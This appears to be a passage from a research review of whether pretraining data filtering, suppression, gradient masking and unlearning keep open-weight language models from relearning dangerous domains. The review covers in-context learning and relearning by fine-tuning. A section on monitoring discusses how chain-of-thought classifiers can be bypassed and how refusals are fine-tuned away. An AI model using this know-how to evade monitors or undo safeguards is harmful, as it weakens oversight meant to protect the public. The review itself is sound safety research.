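These scores look low partly because the marking was strict. Tasks had 16.6 requirements on average, and a model had to meet all of them. If it met each one independently with probability p, it would solve a task with probability p¹⁶·⁶, so a score of 23.7% implies a p of about 0.92. But a model that misunderstands a document will fail several requirements at once, so the true figure is probably lower. Even so, many of the failed answers must have been largely correct. More than a third of GPT-5.1's failures also involved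 formatting errors, which would matter little to someone who wanted the information.

All ten models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The effect of size is also unclear, since most of the developers don't disclose how large their models are. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, fewer than the older GPT-5.1. The stronger models ignored the supplied material less often, but Dou and colleagues found that every model misused it in at least 60% of its failures.

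*CLBench-V* (2026) extended this kind of test to documents with images, such as maps and financial reports. It gave separate scores for finding evidence in the material, applying new information and learning new knowledge. The best overall score among six recent models was 0.28. InternVL3.5, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, came first at finding evidence and learning new knowledge, while Qwen3.5-Plus came first at applying new information. InternVL3.5 is small by current standards, so size alone evidently doesn't determine which model does best.

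The same is true when models learn from their own earlier attempts at a series of related tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its experience kept in the prompt earned an average reward of 0.196, compared with 0.183 for Claude Opus 4.7, which is from Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. The gap is small and may be due to chance.

None of these benchmarks compares several sizes of one model family trained on the same data. The two tests that varied size or compute in a controlled way, with GPT-3 and the pre-1931 models, both found improvement. So the first premise of the erosion argument, that larger models need fewer examples, probably holds for prompts too. But nobody has measured how many fewer examples a larger model needs in its prompt to reach a fixed level of performance in a removed domain.

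### Looking up, applying and judging

The danger of in-context learning depends on what the person needs from the model. A model that only looks up a supplied fact adds little, because someone who has the document could read it themselves. *Deep Ignorance* makes the same point about search tools, which people can use without a model. A model would still save time with a very large collection or a text in a foreign language. It helps more if it can apply a supplied procedure to a new case, and most if it has the expert background and judgement to tell which procedure is right or why one has failed.

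The open-book test showed directly that a filtered model small enough to run on an ordinary workstation can look up a fact in its prompt. Larger filtered models can presumably do this too.

**Applying a procedure.** There is some evidence that models can apply procedures from subjects missing from their training, but it is limited. Models can translate Kalamang when given examples, and the pre-1931 models can make small changes to Python programs. The models in *CL-bench* followed many kinds of invented rules, but they had been trained on a wide range of text about the fields those rules belonged to. For example, training on real law gives a model a large advantage in applying the laws of a fictional country.

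**Background and judgement.** No test has shown a filtered model acquiring background knowledge or judgement from a prompt. In *CL-bench*, every model solved more than 29% of the legal tasks that called for finding and applying explicit provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Even though these models were unfiltered, they did much worse on legal tasks that required judgement, where they had to identify the relevant parties, weigh evidence and give advice. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on those tasks.

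However, a filtered model might not need to get its judgement from the prompt, because it may have learned some of it from neighbouring subjects. Marosi and Antal found this in their chess models even when the training games contained no checks. When these models first faced a check, they ranked the move that was played above every other legal reply in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

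They had even learned part of the rule that a player must get out of check. The test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs. The model with 163 million parameters did so in 78% of pairs, still well short of the 93% to 97% for models trained on ordinary games.

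If real subjects are similar to chess, a larger filtered model would already know more of the background and need less from the prompt, so the missing knowledge might fit on a page. But chess is unusually uniform, and the same sense of a good move applies with or without a check. Marosi and Antal also restored the skill by training, and their models read only chess moves, so nobody could have explained the rule to them in words.

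### What monitoring could catch

Rathi and Radford expect filtering to stay useful even if very capable models can learn a removed domain from their prompts. A model that lacks knowledge of the domain would have to work through a question about it in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A safety classifier that reads this reasoning has much more evidence of what the person is asking for, so it should be harder to fool with a disguised question.

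They argued this without testing it, and how well it works probably depends on the task. Looking up a fact takes almost no reasoning. The filtered models in the open-book test found the answers without any training in following instructions or holding a conversation. For lookups, a monitor would have to rely on the document in the prompt, which it can at least see. Applying an unfamiliar procedure should produce more reasoning for a monitor to read, and working out a field's basic principles should produce still more. The reply is therefore most convincing for the uses that would help a person most.

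A classifier could have less text to work with as models improve, because a more capable model may need fewer written steps to reach the same conclusion and may have learned more of the background from neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford also note that people have found easy ways to get past existing classifiers, so more evidence would make a classifier stronger but not reliable.

They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell medical text from other text. These worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. But the filtered models' activations were much less useful for telling neurology from infectious disease. This suggests that a monitor using a filtered model's activations could detect when a conversation moved into the removed domain but might not be able to separate harmless questions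 from dangerous ones. A separate classifier trained on the full subject wouldn't have that problem.

Filtering also affected how well models learned to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, models with token removal refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

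A developer that runs the model on its own servers can combine all of these measures. It can also use in-context learning to give trusted users access to the removed knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* proposes connecting the model to a database on the removed domain for users such as vetted biologists, while everyone else gets the filtered model alone.

Almost none of these safeguards help once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without the classifier and fine-tune away its refusals. Companies that host open-weight models could still monitor their use, which might catch careless users, but someone who wants to avoid monitoring can run the model elsewhere. The extra reasoning would only take that person some computing time.

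Circuit breaking is the closest equivalent to a monitor built into the weights, since it disrupts the model whenever the removed domain comes up. But fine-tuning can undo it, as the combined attack in *Deep Ignorance* showed. For open-weight models, the remaining protection against in-context learning depends on how hard the right documents are to find and how much expertise it takes to use them. Filtering keeps the model from supplying that expertise only if the model can't learn it from neighbouring subjects or from the documents themselves.

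## Removal methods whose relearning cost rises with model size

Researchers have reported that three removal methods get stronger as models grow: token filtering, suppression during pretraining, and gradient masking. They measured a clear rise in the fine-tuning needed to undo the removal only for suppression. The token filtering result is about how far filtering sets back pretraining, and the gradient masking result is about how much a model learns from text that the developer failed to label. Neither result measures how much training a model needs to relearn what was removed, and a model with no information about a subject can still learn it in a single training step.

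### Token filtering and the 7,000-fold slowdown

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document. Only about 23% of the web documents Rathi and Radford used contained no medical tokens, and only half the tokens in the documents their filter classed as medical were medical. Deleting whole documents therefore removes harmless text and still leaves scattered medical passages behind.

Token filtering works inside the document. In ordinary pretraining, each token adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. Token filtering multiplies each term by a mask m, which is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others:

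loss = Σ mᵢ × (−log pᵢ)

With loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict the word "catheter", but it still reads the word while predicting later ones, so it can learn something about how the word is used. Token removal also replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, but this leaves gaps in the text the model reads.

Rathi and Radford identified medical tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They picked 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running this on all the pretraining text would have taken too much compute,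 so they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did when both damaged knowledge of medicine equally.

The 7,000-fold figure measures effective compute: how much less compute an unfiltered model needs to do equally badly on medical text. The unfiltered models' loss falls with compute C roughly as C^(−α). If L_f and L_b are the medical losses of a filtered and an unfiltered model trained with the same compute, then

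slowdown = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α)

Because α is small, modest differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With a hypothetical α of 0.05, a filtered model's slowdown is 30-fold if its loss is 19% higher and 7,000-fold if its loss is 56% higher. The slowdown grows with model size because the filtered models' medical loss, L_f, falls less steeply than L_b as compute increases, so the ratio L_f / L_b rises.

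The exact ratio of 7,000 is uncertain because it seems to rely on extending the trend well below the smallest unfiltered model trained for the comparison, which had 61 million parameters and used about 1/890 of the largest model's compute. The effect is clearly large, though. The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the token-filtered ones answered everyday health questions correctly 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model.

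### Why the slowdown is not a relearning cost

The slowdown compares two pretraining runs that both start from random weights. The unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute is tiny and has learned a little about everything, including medicine. The filtered model has the same medical loss but has the grammar, general knowledge and biology of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, so fine-tuning only has to add the missing medicine.

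A small experiment in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much general pretraining helps a model learn a new task. They trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to tell world news from business news. The pretrained model, with no earlier training on the task, reached the target in about 75 steps, while the same network starting from random weights had not reached it after 1,000.

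The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the medical models. Measured by effective compute, token removal set the largest model back about 230 times as much as document filtering did (7,000 divided by 30). When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the same models, undoing token removal took only about 9 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering.

The slowdown therefore can't be converted into examples, steps or money for a person who already has the weights.

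### Suppression during pretraining

Filtering only withholds medical text. The model gets no signal about how to behave when it meets some, and it can still pick up medicine from what remains. Glarou and Jaggi used the deleted documents to push in the opposite direction. Their method, DETER, pretrains on filtered text as usual, but after every 50 ordinary steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on deleted medical documents:

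- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on filtered text)
- suppression step: θ ← θ + cη × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the learning rate, and c is the suppression strength, which is 5 for most models. The extra steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

They set a stricter threshold for suppressing text than for deleting it. The suppression steps used only the most clearly medical quarter of the deleted text, because suppressing a general document would train the model to get worse at something it was meant to keep.

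When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining, the model with 521 million parameters needed only 6% more fine-tuning to relearn the removed knowledge than after filtering alone. Suppression during pretraining raised the amount 13.5-fold, with about the same loss on general text. In the finished model, a penalty for drifting from its original predictions on the filtered text protected its other abilities. During pretraining, the ordinary training steps between suppression steps protect those abilities.

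**Separate optimizer states.** An optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the direction and size of each update. Glarou and Jaggi kept one set of averages for ordinary steps and another for suppression steps. When they used a single set for both in a model with 113 million parameters, suppression looked far stronger, raising the PubMed loss by 11.0 instead of 0.5. But nearly all the extra PubMed loss disappeared in the first few fine-tuning steps, and relearning took no longer (1.62 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 1.66 with separate sets). The single set also raised the loss on biology papers by 25.6 instead of 0.6.

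Loss masking has to start early. Rathi and Radford found that waiting until 40% of the way through pretraining made it roughly ten times less effective by their compute measure, presumably because the model learned medicine in the meantime. DETER filters documents from the beginning, so delaying its suppression steps doesn't have that drawback. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, starting those steps 60% of the way through made models of all three sizes harder to retrain, but it did more damage to their knowledge of biology.

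They suggest that suppression can start earlier in larger models. At 521 million parameters, suppression from the start kept about 85% of the resistance of the late start and harmed biology less. But the share kept was 83% at 113 million parameters and 60% at 224 million, so it doesn't rise steadily with model size.

### What suppression costs the rest of the model

A developer could make almost any model hard to retrain by damaging it badly enough, so resistance to relearning should be compared with the loss of general performance. Glarou and Jaggi varied the suppression strength at three model sizes, with suppression starting 60% of the way through pretraining. At first, stronger suppression added a lot of resistance with little general damage, but beyond a certain point it mostly added damage. Larger models gained more resistance for the same increase in general loss and reached a higher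 maximum resistance.

This comparison stopped at 521 million parameters, so it doesn't depend on the weaker suppression they used in their largest model. The side effects in their main experiment point the same way. Subtracting the losses after filtering alone from those after filtering with suppression gives the harm due to suppression itself:

| Model size | General text | Answers to biology questions | Answers to medical questions |
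|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | +0.05 | +0.52 | +2.55 |
| 224M | +0.05 | +0.43 | +2.95 |
| 521M | +0.06 | +0.30 | +3.42 |
| 1,030M | +0.03 | +0.15 | +2.82 |

As model size increased up to 521 million parameters, the harm to medicine grew while the harm to biology shrank. The harm to biology is smaller still in the last row, but some of that drop is due to the weaker setting.

Glarou and Jaggi offer a tentative explanation. Early in pretraining, a model may use the same internal features for medical text as for everything else, so gradient ascent on medical text damages features used for other subjects. Later, the model develops features specific to medicine, and suppression can target those alone. If larger models separate subjects earlier, suppression can be selective for more of the run. They left checking this against the models' internal features to future work.

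Some of the training needed for relearning may have little to do with missing knowledge. At 521 million parameters, suppression raised the PubMed loss by 11.1. A model that guessed evenly across a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the size Rathi and Radford used, would have a total loss of about 11.5. If Glarou and Jaggi used the same vocabulary, their suppressed model predicted medical text worse than even guessing would. It can only do that by detecting something about the text and giving the likely words very low probabilities. Fine-tuning then has to reverse this suppression before it can teach any medicine.

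The avoidance apparently contributes to the resistance. In a variant that stopped lowering a token's probability once it fell below chance, the smallest model had a worse trade-off between resistance and general loss. But a high starting loss can't fully explain the resistance, because the experiment with shared optimizer averages also produced a very high medical loss, which disappeared almost immediately.

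Suppression also leaves a less useful model after relearning. When the suppressed model with 521 million parameters reached parity on PubMed, its loss on general questions was 0.71 higher than the unfiltered model's, up from 0.28 higher before fine-tuning. The document-filtered model's loss was only 0.15 higher. Someone who wanted a capable assistant that also knew the missing subject would have to repair this damage too, and the number of tokens needed to reach parity doesn't include that extra training.

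The evidence for a rise with size is weaker when suppression is compared with token filtering. In the longer attacks, the token-filtered model caught up with the suppressed one on medical questions earlier at 1,030 million parameters than at 521 million. Weaker suppression and heavier token filtering at the larger size could explain this. Glarou and Jaggi also suspect that suppression without good filtering would work less well in larger models, which might have enough capacity to learn medicine from ordinary text without showing it on the suppressed documents. They propose combining suppression with token filtering, but haven't tested this.

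### Confining a subject to removable weights

Gradient masking doesn't try to keep the model from learning the subject. It tries to control where in the network the learning goes. In a model with 254 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. The way they trained the model depended on how they had labelled the text:

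- Text labelled as biology updates only the reserved weights. The model reads the text with its whole network, but the training program sets all other updates to zero.
- Text labelled as safe updates only the other weights. The program switches off the reserved weights while the model reads, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text updates everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. One training run therefore yields two models, one with knowledge of the subject for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

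The method is meant to tolerate labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in the subject, even unlabelled text on that subject should mostly update those weights. Shilov and colleagues found signs of this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the removed domain. Without masking, Spanish stories updated the reserved weights much more than English ones did.

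They then measured how much Spanish still reached the rest of the network. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on the English stories plus known amounts of Spanish to see what loss each amount produced. A masked model that had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens did only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000. The leakage rate is 965,000 divided by 144 million, or 0.7%. Plain filtering would have a leakage rate of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

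Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest, it stayed below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. The training text grew along with the model, so the same percentage of unlabelled text meant about eight times as many unlabelled tokens in the largest model as in the smallest. Leakage measured in tokens would have fallen only if the rate dropped more than eightfold, so the larger models may not have learned less Spanish. English and Spanish are also much easier to tell apart than dangerous and ordinary biology, which share most of their vocabulary.

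Shilov and colleagues ran their relearning test at only one model size, so it doesn't show whether relearning takes more training in larger models. The masked model needed 92 million biology tokens to recover the subject, the same number as the model whose filter had also removed neighbouring subjects. Some of the masked model's resistance may come from its slightly weaker general training, since it relearned at about the same pace as a biology-filtered model that they had stopped early, at a similar level of general performance.

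### Learning from nothing in one step

Deeb and Roger define removal as leaving no information about the removed answer in the final weights. Rosati and colleagues proved, with an example small enough to work through by hand, that removal in this sense does not guarantee resistance to relearning, even though one might expect that a person would have to teach the model the subject from the beginning.

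Let the input x be either +1 or −1, and let the correct answer y equal x. The model's output is a × x, where a is a single weight. The developer trains other weights on safe data and leaves a at 0. The output is then 0 for every input, so it carries no information about the answer. The weights carry no information about the removed data either, because training never used it.

Now someone fine-tunes the model on correct answers. Since x² = 1, the squared error is

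½(ax − x)² = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient is a − 1, which equals −1 at the start. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent changes a to 0 − (−1) = 1, and the model gets every answer right after one step. Therefore, no rule based only on the information in a released model can guarantee that relearning will take more than one step.

A second example shows how little the outputs reveal. Suppose that the output is a × b × x, so that the gradients are b(ab − 1) for a and a(ab − 1) for b. Two models have a = 0, but one has b = 1 and the other has b = 0. Both always output 0. The model with b = 1 learns the task in one step, just as before. In the model with b = 0, both gradients are zero, and gradient descent never moves it. (A small change to its weights by hand would be enough to get it started.)

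The first model learns quickly because its input already contains the features the task needs, and it only has to learn the final connection. A filtered language model is similar if the biology it still knows is closely related to the removed domain. Larger models presumably have more of these useful features, so relearning could become easier with size even if the filter missed nothing.

Rosati and colleagues present this as a limit on guarantees, and accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow relearning in practice. In their news experiment, they taught BERT-Tiny to recognise the two kinds of story and then made it unlearn them. Relearning took about 252 steps, more than three times as long as the pretrained model took to learn the task for the first time. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model was much worse at the topics the unlearned model had kept. Still,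 actively removing knowledge can apparently make it harder to learn than if the model had never had it, which is also the idea behind suppression.

That extra resistance was fragile. Many different settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same outputs, but gradient descent learns faster from some settings than from others. Rosati and colleagues rewrote one of the unlearned models in an equivalent form, without any training, and the number of relearning steps fell from 280 to 25.

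They did something similar with the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*. During short fine-tuning runs on multiple-choice questions, rewriting the filtered model made its training score match the unfiltered model's. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for such changes.

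That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The runs used one simple optimizer and a single learning rate, and the rewritten filtered model still scored somewhat lower on average than the unfiltered model on held-out questions. The runs also trained on about a thousand questions, whereas the original test used 300 million tokens of documents. But the experiment does show that two models can relearn at different speeds without differing in what they know. Rathi and Radford searched for the fastest learning rate for each model, as did Glarou and Jaggi, which removes part of this problem. Neither pair tried equivalent forms of the weights, so some of the resistance to suppression they measured could depend on the form of the weights.

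### Blocking the gradients instead of the answers

If information at release doesn't determine the speed of relearning, a defence might do better to target the gradients. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, start from a bound on what one small fine-tuning step can achieve:

gain in score ≤ η × K × ‖g‖

Here η is the learning rate, K is how sharply the score can respond to changes in the weights, and g is the part of the gradient that affects the forbidden subject. The bound leaves out terms that are negligible for very small steps. It does not include the model's current score, which unlearning can push to zero while leaving g as large as before.

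To test this, they took a model with 2 billion parameters that had never seen a set of facts about 20 invented authors. They applied several unlearning methods using some of the facts, then fine-tuned the model on others. After RMU, the model's score for reproducing the answers rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with fine-tuning. After NPO, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, it rose from 0.112 to 0.326. The RMU score was still lower after fine-tuning, but its very low starting value had understated how much the model could still learn.

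Their own method first trains a throwaway copy of the model on the defender's facts to find which internal gates become more active. It then trains the original model to push the inputs of those gates far below zero, where the gate's response is almost flat. The gradient through a gate is proportional to the slope of this response. For the type of gate in these models, the slope is 0.5 at an input of 0 and about −0.01 at an input of −6, so the gradient shrinks about 40-fold. This moves the model towards the state with b = 0 in the example above, where the gradient was zero.

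In practice, the seal was only partial. The average slope of the chosen gates on forbidden text fell by about 24% in the 2-billion-parameter model. A model can also learn through parts of the network that aren't sealed. When Li and colleagues blocked updates to the most responsive tenth of the channels in each layer, the model still made three quarters of its usual progress.

The table shows the models' extraction scores (out of 100) after five passes through the attacker's facts. In the third column, the defender prepared the model with different facts about the same authors. In the last column, the defender had the same facts that the attacker would use.

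| Model | No defence | Sealed with different facts | Sealed with the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

With different facts, the realistic case for a broad subject, sealing cut the Qwen score by 34% at 2 billion parameters and 17% at 4 billion, but had no useful effect at 9 billion. The Llama results show no steady trend, but the benefit was again largest in the smallest model.

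The larger undefended Qwen models also learned the facts much faster than the smaller ones, while the Llama models hardly differed. Li and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each model, which could partly explain the jump in the Qwen family. Still, the defence failed on the model that learned fastest, which is the case that matters for the erosion argument.

Sealing with the same facts halved the 9-billion-parameter model's score, so a developer might use it to protect a short list of known secrets. But sealing mostly delayed relearning, since the score reached 96 within ten passes while the model kept at least 90% of its general performance.

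No one has yet tested suppression during pretraining at this scale. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was about half the size of the smallest Qwen model in the table, and sealing still appeared to work on that Qwen model.

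## Gains in data efficiency that do not come from model size

The amount of training a model needs to relearn removed knowledge could fall below what we measure today even if models stopped growing, because researchers keep finding ways to train them with less compute and less text. Some of these methods produce better base models (pretrained models before any fine-tuning) of the same size, some improve fine-tuning, and some help a model learn more from a small collection of documents.

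Better pretraining recipes improve only later releases, because they can't change weights that are already public, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But better fine-tuning methods and better ways of preparing the text also work on old weights. The safety margin of a filtered model released today can therefore shrink for years afterwards, and the developer can't recall the weights.

### Better base models at the same size

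In a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, one writer's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks quickly become too easy to track long-term trends. The writer, who was not speaking for the organisation, also thinks much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

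A small-scale experiment from September 2026 supports that. Researchers took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and compared how much compute the models needed to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold over the period, and better recipes (architecture, optimizer and training settings) cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold product of the two separate gains.

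The budget was tiny by current standards, and the researchers suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

Neither the 12-fold gain nor the 3.7-fold gain measures sample efficiency. The first came from choosing better text, which doesn't help someone who already has a fixed set of documents on a removed domain. The second is more relevant, since an optimizer that learns faster from web pages may also learn faster from biomedical papers. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, the smallest document-filtered model needed half as many tokens with one optimizer as with another.

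Better pretraining data could make a later model easier to retrain, because a model that has learned more biology from permitted text has less left to learn about medicine. But Chang and colleagues found that longer pretraining on other subjects didn't help a model absorb new facts, so any benefit would probably be limited to material that follows from what the model already knows. The existing relearning tests compared filtered models of different sizes. Researchers could measure the effect of better data by repeating a test on filtered models of one size, built with the recipes and data of different years.

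Cheaper pretraining also limits how much protection any removal method can give. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and predicted text better than any publicly available open base model. An organisation with that kind of money, a similar recipe and text on the dangerous subject could train an unfiltered model from scratch. Making a filtered model more expensive to retrain than that would add no protection.

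### What the loss records show

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published records of their base models' loss over several years, and both show it falling. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use base-model loss as a shared basis for safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's curve.

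OpenAI reported the log-perplexity of 13 models on the same sample of its own code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average loss per token in natural logarithms. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37% (e⁻⁰·⁹⁹) for GPT-3.5 to 47% (e⁻⁰·⁷⁶) for the model at 0.76.

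Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss happened quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, a fall as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would take about six months.

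*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's record includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last with a much lower loss. It also cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, so the company's progress can't have come only from larger training runs.

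The records show that base models are improving fast and that OpenAI's improved much faster in 2026 than before, but they are weaker evidence that the new pace will last. In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of saved-up research and spare computing power at once. If so, part of the acceleration was a one-time catch-up. The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI's test sample was small, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how later models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are generally harder to predict, so losses per token aren't comparable across such a change.

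Even a perfectly measured fall in loss wouldn't show that models learn from fewer examples. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls as developers add parameters, data or compute. The loss alone doesn't show which of these changed. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 experiments, larger models reached any given loss with less text, so a small model and a large one can reach the same loss after very different amounts of training data.

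OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute, which Raschka would like on the horizontal axis. The test sample was also all code, so putting more code in the training mix would lower the loss on that sample even if the model learned no better. To measure sample efficiency, the companies would have to train each model on the same unfamiliar material and publish its loss against the amount of text it had trained on.

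Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to reason this way may be better at using a document in its prompt, which would make filtering less effective without changing the loss.

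### Better fine-tuning

People who fine-tune a model on a narrow subject often mix in some general text so that the model doesn't forget everything else. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that this also helps the model learn the narrow subject. Their models had 150 million parameters and were trained on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were on the target subject. Adding general text during fine-tuning improved results by as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target text, or about 7.5 million tokens instead of 4 million.

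The method helped more when pretraining had contained less of the target subject, as is the case after filtering. However, the gains in larger models were modest. With 8 billion parameters, the method raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

Not all relearning tests account for this. Shilov and colleagues mixed other Wikipedia articles into their biology text, but the two medical tests fine-tuned on PubMed papers. Both pairs of researchers searched for the best learning rate, but that search can't show how much adding different text would help. Mixing in general text, a method published only two months after Rathi and Radford's paper, might therefore have lowered their token counts. General text is easy to find, so the method's main drawback is the extra compute.

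Some fine-tuning results that look like gains in sample efficiency come from drawing out knowledge the model already has. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis (Yang, 2026), describes a 32-billion-parameter model that became competitive at reasoning after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen problems with worked solutions. Yang argues that no model could learn mathematics from 1,000 problems, so the ability must already have been in the pretrained weights. This suggests that a few examples could also restore knowledge after unlearning, which tends to leave it in place, but the result has little bearing on a filtered model that never learned the subject.

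### Getting more from a small corpus

Language models learn poorly from small collections of documents. Yang calls this "highly data-inefficient" and attributes it to a lack of variety. A popular subject appears on the web in thousands of forms, including textbooks, arguments, summaries and exam questions, while a specialist subject may appear in a single report. Yang's remedy, first published in 2025 with Neil Band and other colleagues, is to have a language model write the missing kinds of text.

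The method, EntiGraph, lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts, and has a language model write passages about how they are connected. Even a short document can yield a lot of text, since 50 entities form 1,225 pairs. The student model then continues pretraining on the new passages, mixed with some general text to prevent forgetting.

Yang tested this on 265 articles and books. Other recent work on adapting a model to a domain had used corpora at least 10,000 times larger. GPT-4 wrote the synthetic passages, and the student had to answer questions about the originals. The student's accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, up to 455 million, or about 1.7 million per original document.

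Because the rise is logarithmic, each doubling of synthetic tokens adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 200 million to 400 million tokens therefore helps no more than going from 1 million to 2 million. The method needs fewer source documents but more compute, and each additional percentage point takes more compute than the last.

EntiGraph beat a version that only rephrased the documents, and Yang thinks this is because writing about different entities forces the text to vary. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier trained Llama 2 models on paraphrases of Wikipedia articles and found no consistent improvement. In Park and colleagues' experiments with hypothetical news, models learned much more from questions and answers about the news than from the news itself, which also suggests that variety helps.

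One objection is that the student may have been learning from GPT-4 as well as from the documents. Yang acknowledged this possibility for EntiGraph and then, with another group of colleagues, tried a method that rules it out by using no stronger model at any stage. This method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, finds pairs of related documents in the pretraining data, trains a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and then uses that model to expand the whole collection.

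The evaluation compared bootstrapping from 10 billion tokens of unique text with a baseline that repeated the same text and an ideal version that had 20 times as much unique text. Bootstrapping achieved about 43% of the ideal version's gain over the baseline in question-answering accuracy at 3 billion parameters and about 58% at 6 billion. Larger models may therefore benefit more from synthetic expansion, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Someone with a few hundred documents couldn't use the method directly, because it has to find related pairs in a very large collection.

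If a model that already knows the removed subject writes the training text, it could add facts that the documents leave out, and the filtered model would then be partly learning from an unfiltered one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of transfer, called distillation, among the threats that researchers have yet to study alongside methods for resisting retraining. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests to write such text, but it can't control what people do with someone else's unfiltered open-weight model.

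If the writer doesn't know the subject, it can rearrange the facts in the documents but can't add any, and it may introduce errors. Yang's group found factual mistakes in the text generated by the bootstrapping method, though fewer when they trained at a larger scale. An error rate that does little harm to general question answering could make technical instructions useless, and someone without expertise would struggle to spot the mistakes.

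Synthetic expansion also makes token counts harder to interpret. At 1.7 million tokens per document, about 175 documents would yield 300 million tokens, roughly the amount that O'Brien's team used on the *Deep Ignorance* models. But those 175 documents contain far fewer facts than 300 million tokens of distinct text, so the model would learn less from them. Researchers who measure relearning in tokens should therefore report how much of the text was distinct.

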